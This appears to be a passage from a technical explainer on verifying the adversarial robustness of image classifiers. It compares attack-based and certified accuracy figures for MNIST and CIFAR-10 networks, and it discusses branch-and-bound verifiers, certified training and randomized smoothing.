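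The table gives some of their results, as error rates, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The integer-programming column gives a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | PGD | Integer programming | Best triangle bound | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
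| For provability | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For provability | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the network trained against PGD, that computation lowered the provable error rate by about 10 percentage points, leaving it 46 points above the error rate PGD found. On ten images per dataset, Salman and colleagues also compared the distance at which PGD found an error with the distance they could prove safe. For CIFAR-10, the PGD distance was between 1.5 and 2 times the provably safe one. They concluded that faster or more accurate versions of the same relaxation would not close the gap.

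The limit applies only to methods that relax each layer separately. Verifiers can avoid it, for instance, by treating several ReLUs together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a relaxation that still handles one ReLU at a time but is tighter than the triangle relaxation. The paper's fast verifier beat the best result possible under the limit.

### Branch and bound

The most successful way to overcome the limit has been to split the problem. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. The margin is 0.25 + 0.5x on the right and 0.25 − 0.5x on the left, so it is at least 0.25 on both sides. In a large network, the verifier splits on one ReLU at a time, as the integer-programming solver does, fixing it as on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each half separately.

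A large network may need hundreds of thousands of splits, so each bound has to be quick to compute. CROWN replaces every undecided ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, then works backward from the output to get a single linear formula in the pixels, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute. Graphics processors can do this for many halves at once. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added a way to use the splits fully, which CROWN lacked.

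In the example, ReLU(x) equals x in the half where x ≥ 0. With zero as the line below ReLU(−x), the margin there is at least 0.25 + 0.5x. The minimum of this bound over the whole ball is −0.25, at x = −1, which is outside this half. β-CROWN subtracts βx from the formula, where β is any nonnegative number. Since x is never negative in this half, the subtraction cannot raise the formula there, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25 everywhere. A different line below ReLU(−x) would also have worked on such a small network, but in general the verifier needs the β terms to make full use of its splits.

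The verifier picks its β values, and the slopes of the lower lines, by gradient ascent, which can get stuck just as PGD can. An attack that gets stuck at a poor point makes the network look more robust than it is. Every choice of β gives a true bound, however, so a verifier that gets stuck only gives a looser bound and may not prove robustness. A user can therefore stop the verifier at any time and keep whatever it has proved.

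Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 verification problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit for each. β-CROWN took an average of 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3% of the problems, while an older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs took 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36%.

Its successor α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 verification contest, Kaulen and colleagues report, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among the seven ranked tools. An earlier version also won in 2021. The 2025 contest had 16 regular tests and nine additional ones. For each test, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the ranking compares tools with each other and doesn't measure how large a network they can handle. The time limits for all the cases in a test could total at most six hours, so a test with 200 cases would allow less than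 two minutes per case on average.

### Training for certification

A network's makers can also raise the lower end by training the network to be easy to verify. Adversarial training lowers a loss that is never more than the true worst loss, and training on interval arithmetic lowers one that is never less. Interval training is safe, but it restricts the network so much that accuracy suffers even on unaltered images. Most of the best recent methods mix the two:

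(1 − w) · (loss at the attack's point) + w · (loss from interval bounds)

The mixture is not a bound on anything, but it doesn't have to be, because a complete verifier checks the finished network. As w falls from a high value, accuracy under attack rises, and certified accuracy rises with it at first. Below some value of w, the verifier can no longer prove robustness for many inputs, and certified accuracy collapses.

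Researchers train with interval bounds even though these are the loosest available. When they tried tighter relaxations, they got worse networks. The usual explanation is that the tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights, which makes training harder.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, improved on the mixture by having the network imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. In Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the network under attack instead learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered image. Their comparison, from June 2026, includes these CIFAR-10 results:

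| Method | No attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | No attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Mixture (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The best certified accuracy in the comparison is 65.08% at a radius of 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. The newer methods gained nine points over training on intervals alone at 2/255, but ReLU networks gained barely half a point at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius.

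SortNet's design prevents any output from changing by more than the largest pixel change, so a margin above 2ε proves robustness without a verifier. The same theorem underlies the CLEVER score, which estimates the steepest slope from samples instead of guaranteeing it by design. De Palma notes that networks like SortNet also benefit from generated training images, which the comparison leaves out, so 40.39% may not be the highest figure reached.

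Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the network. This classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when random noise is added to the picture. If that class comes up with probability at least p, and p is above ½, the new classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so an evaluator runs the network on thousands of noisy copies and derives a lower limit that holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. For this reason De Palma calls the certificate probabilistic. It depends on the noise level and the number of copies, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports separate accuracy curves for different values of each. With σ = 0.25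 and p = 0.99, the certified L2 distance is 0.58, but for a CIFAR-10 image the largest L∞ ball that fits inside has a radius of 2.7/255. The certificate also doesn't cover the original network, which may still misclassify a picture that the smoothed classifier is certified to get right.

### Two bounds on one network

At 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 73.71% and the best certified accuracy is 40.39%. It is tempting to call the 33 points between them the unknown part of robust accuracy. But the figures belong to two different networks. SortNet's robust accuracy can't be anywhere near 73.71%, because it classifies only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. And SortNet's proofs don't set any lower limit for the leaderboard's top network. To measure what is unknown, both figures have to come from the same network, and few publications give both. Of the 99 entries on RobustBench's list,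 only one comes with a proved figure. These are some pairs for CIFAR-10:

| Network | ε | No attack | Under attack | Certified | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for provability, from RobustBench | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.4 |
| Trained for provability, Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.9 |
| Trained against PGD, De Palma | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 41.6 |
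| Trained for provability, Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.3 |
| Trained against PGD, De Palma | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 72.1 |
| CNN-A, trained against attacks, Wang and colleagues | 2/255 | not given | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6.0 |
| CNN-B, trained against attacks, Wang and colleagues | 2/255 | not given | 65.0% | 46.5% | 18.5 |

The attack was AutoAttack in the first five rows and PGD with 200 steps in the last two.

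For networks trained to be verifiable, the interval is narrow, and robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within one percentage point. For De Palma's adversarially trained networks, the verifier proved almost nothing in ten minutes per image, so the interval is about as wide as it could be. Verifiers proved a good deal about the two networks tested by Wang and colleagues, which were also adversarially trained, so design and size must matter too.

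The certified accuracies of zero come from subsets of the test set. Verifying the adversarially trained networks is so slow that De Palma tried only the first 500 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, this produced a certified accuracy of 32.6% for a network with 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. On CIFAR-10 the first 500 images seem typical, since the certified accuracies of the provability-trained networks hardly differ between those 500 and the whole test set. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of roughly zero for their own adversarially trained networks because the verifier certified none of the first ten images. At 95% confidence, zero successes in ten images are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%, while zero successes in 500 limit it to about 0.6%.

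If two networks' intervals overlap, the intervals don't show which network has the higher robust accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma's provability-trained network has 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 35.5% certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy could be up to six points higher or more than 35 points lower. That network ranks first by accuracy under attack and last by certified accuracy, and neither ranking is evidence about which network has the higher robust accuracy.

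The same thing happens with two networks trained to be provably robust. When Melis and colleagues retrained networks with their own method and De Palma's in one setup at 2/255, the intervals were 65.20% to 68.38% for their method and 59.80% to 69.97% for De Palma's. The second network may be more robust, or it may just be harder to verify. Its settings may also have been wrong for this setup, since the published certified accuracy for De Palma's method is almost five points higher than in this retraining.

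### Weak proofs or weak attacks

A wide interval means that, for many images, the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof of robustness. The interval is wide mainly because the verifier failed to prove robustness if most of these images are robust, or because the attack missed errors if most are vulnerable.

People who trust the attacks can point out that better proofs have narrowed the interval more than better attacks have. Wang and colleagues compared several verifiers on one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, using 200 test images. PGD left 76.5% accuracy. CROWN proved 1.0% of the images robust, a much slower method proved 43.4%, a third proved 44.5%, and β-CROWN proved 70.5%. Since the network was the same throughout, nearly all of the 75-point interval between the PGD and CROWN figures was due to weak proofs. The third method left 64 images undecided, and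 β-CROWN proved at least 52 of them robust. Accuracy under attack has changed much less for well-tested networks. Several years of new attacks lowered it by three points for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group.

There is also reason to expect weak proofs on adversarially trained networks, because their training does not limit how many ReLUs can switch inside the ball, and these ReLUs slow a verifier down.

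However, the results for the 52 images may not hold for the rest. A verifier proves the easiest images first, and those tend to be robust by a wide margin, so the undecided images may include a larger share of vulnerable ones. On CNN-B, the better verifier resolved only about 17 of the 54 images the previous one had left undecided.

The exact results support distrust of the attacks. On the small MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained against PGD, the attack missed at least two thirds of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.3. Without the exact solver, an evaluator would have seen a low error rate under attack and no proofs of robustness, and could easily have concluded that the proof method was too weak. AutoAttack would probably have done better than PGD did there, but nobody has an exact worst-case error rate to check it against for an adversarially trained network of practical size.

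The MNIST results of Salman and colleagues show that the interval can come from loose proofs or weak attacks. On the provability-trained network at ε = 0.1, the triangle bound was 2.8 points from the true error rate and PGD was 1.1 points from it. At ε = 0.3, the triangle bound was off by 0.3 points and PGD by 2.6, so the attack accounted for most of the interval. On the network trained against PGD, loose proofs accounted for at least 27 of the 46 points, because integer programming later proved that share of the inputs robust. The solver found errors that PGD had missed on only 0.4 percent of inputs. It left 18 points undecided, which could come from loose proofs or missed attacks.

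Narrow intervals can't settle the question either. On the provability-trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, AutoAttack's estimate is within about one percentage point of the true robust accuracy, which is good evidence that the attack works well on them. But training on interval bounds keeps a network's behavior inside the perturbation ball simple, which probably makes the network easier to attack as well as to verify. Adversarial training has no interval-bound term in its loss, and it can succeed partly by making the remaining errors harder to find.

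For the adversarially trained networks in the table, I think much of the interval's width comes from weak proofs, since verifiers have so often caught up with attacks on smaller networks of the same kind. This is a judgment about where in the interval the true value probably lies, so it can't replace the lower end. It is also less reliable for the leaders of a public ranking than for an ordinary network. People submit the networks that do best under AutoAttack, and a network can do well there either because it is robust or because AutoAttack's four attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. The MeanSparse entries reached the top of the list partly for the second reason, which only an attack built for them revealed.
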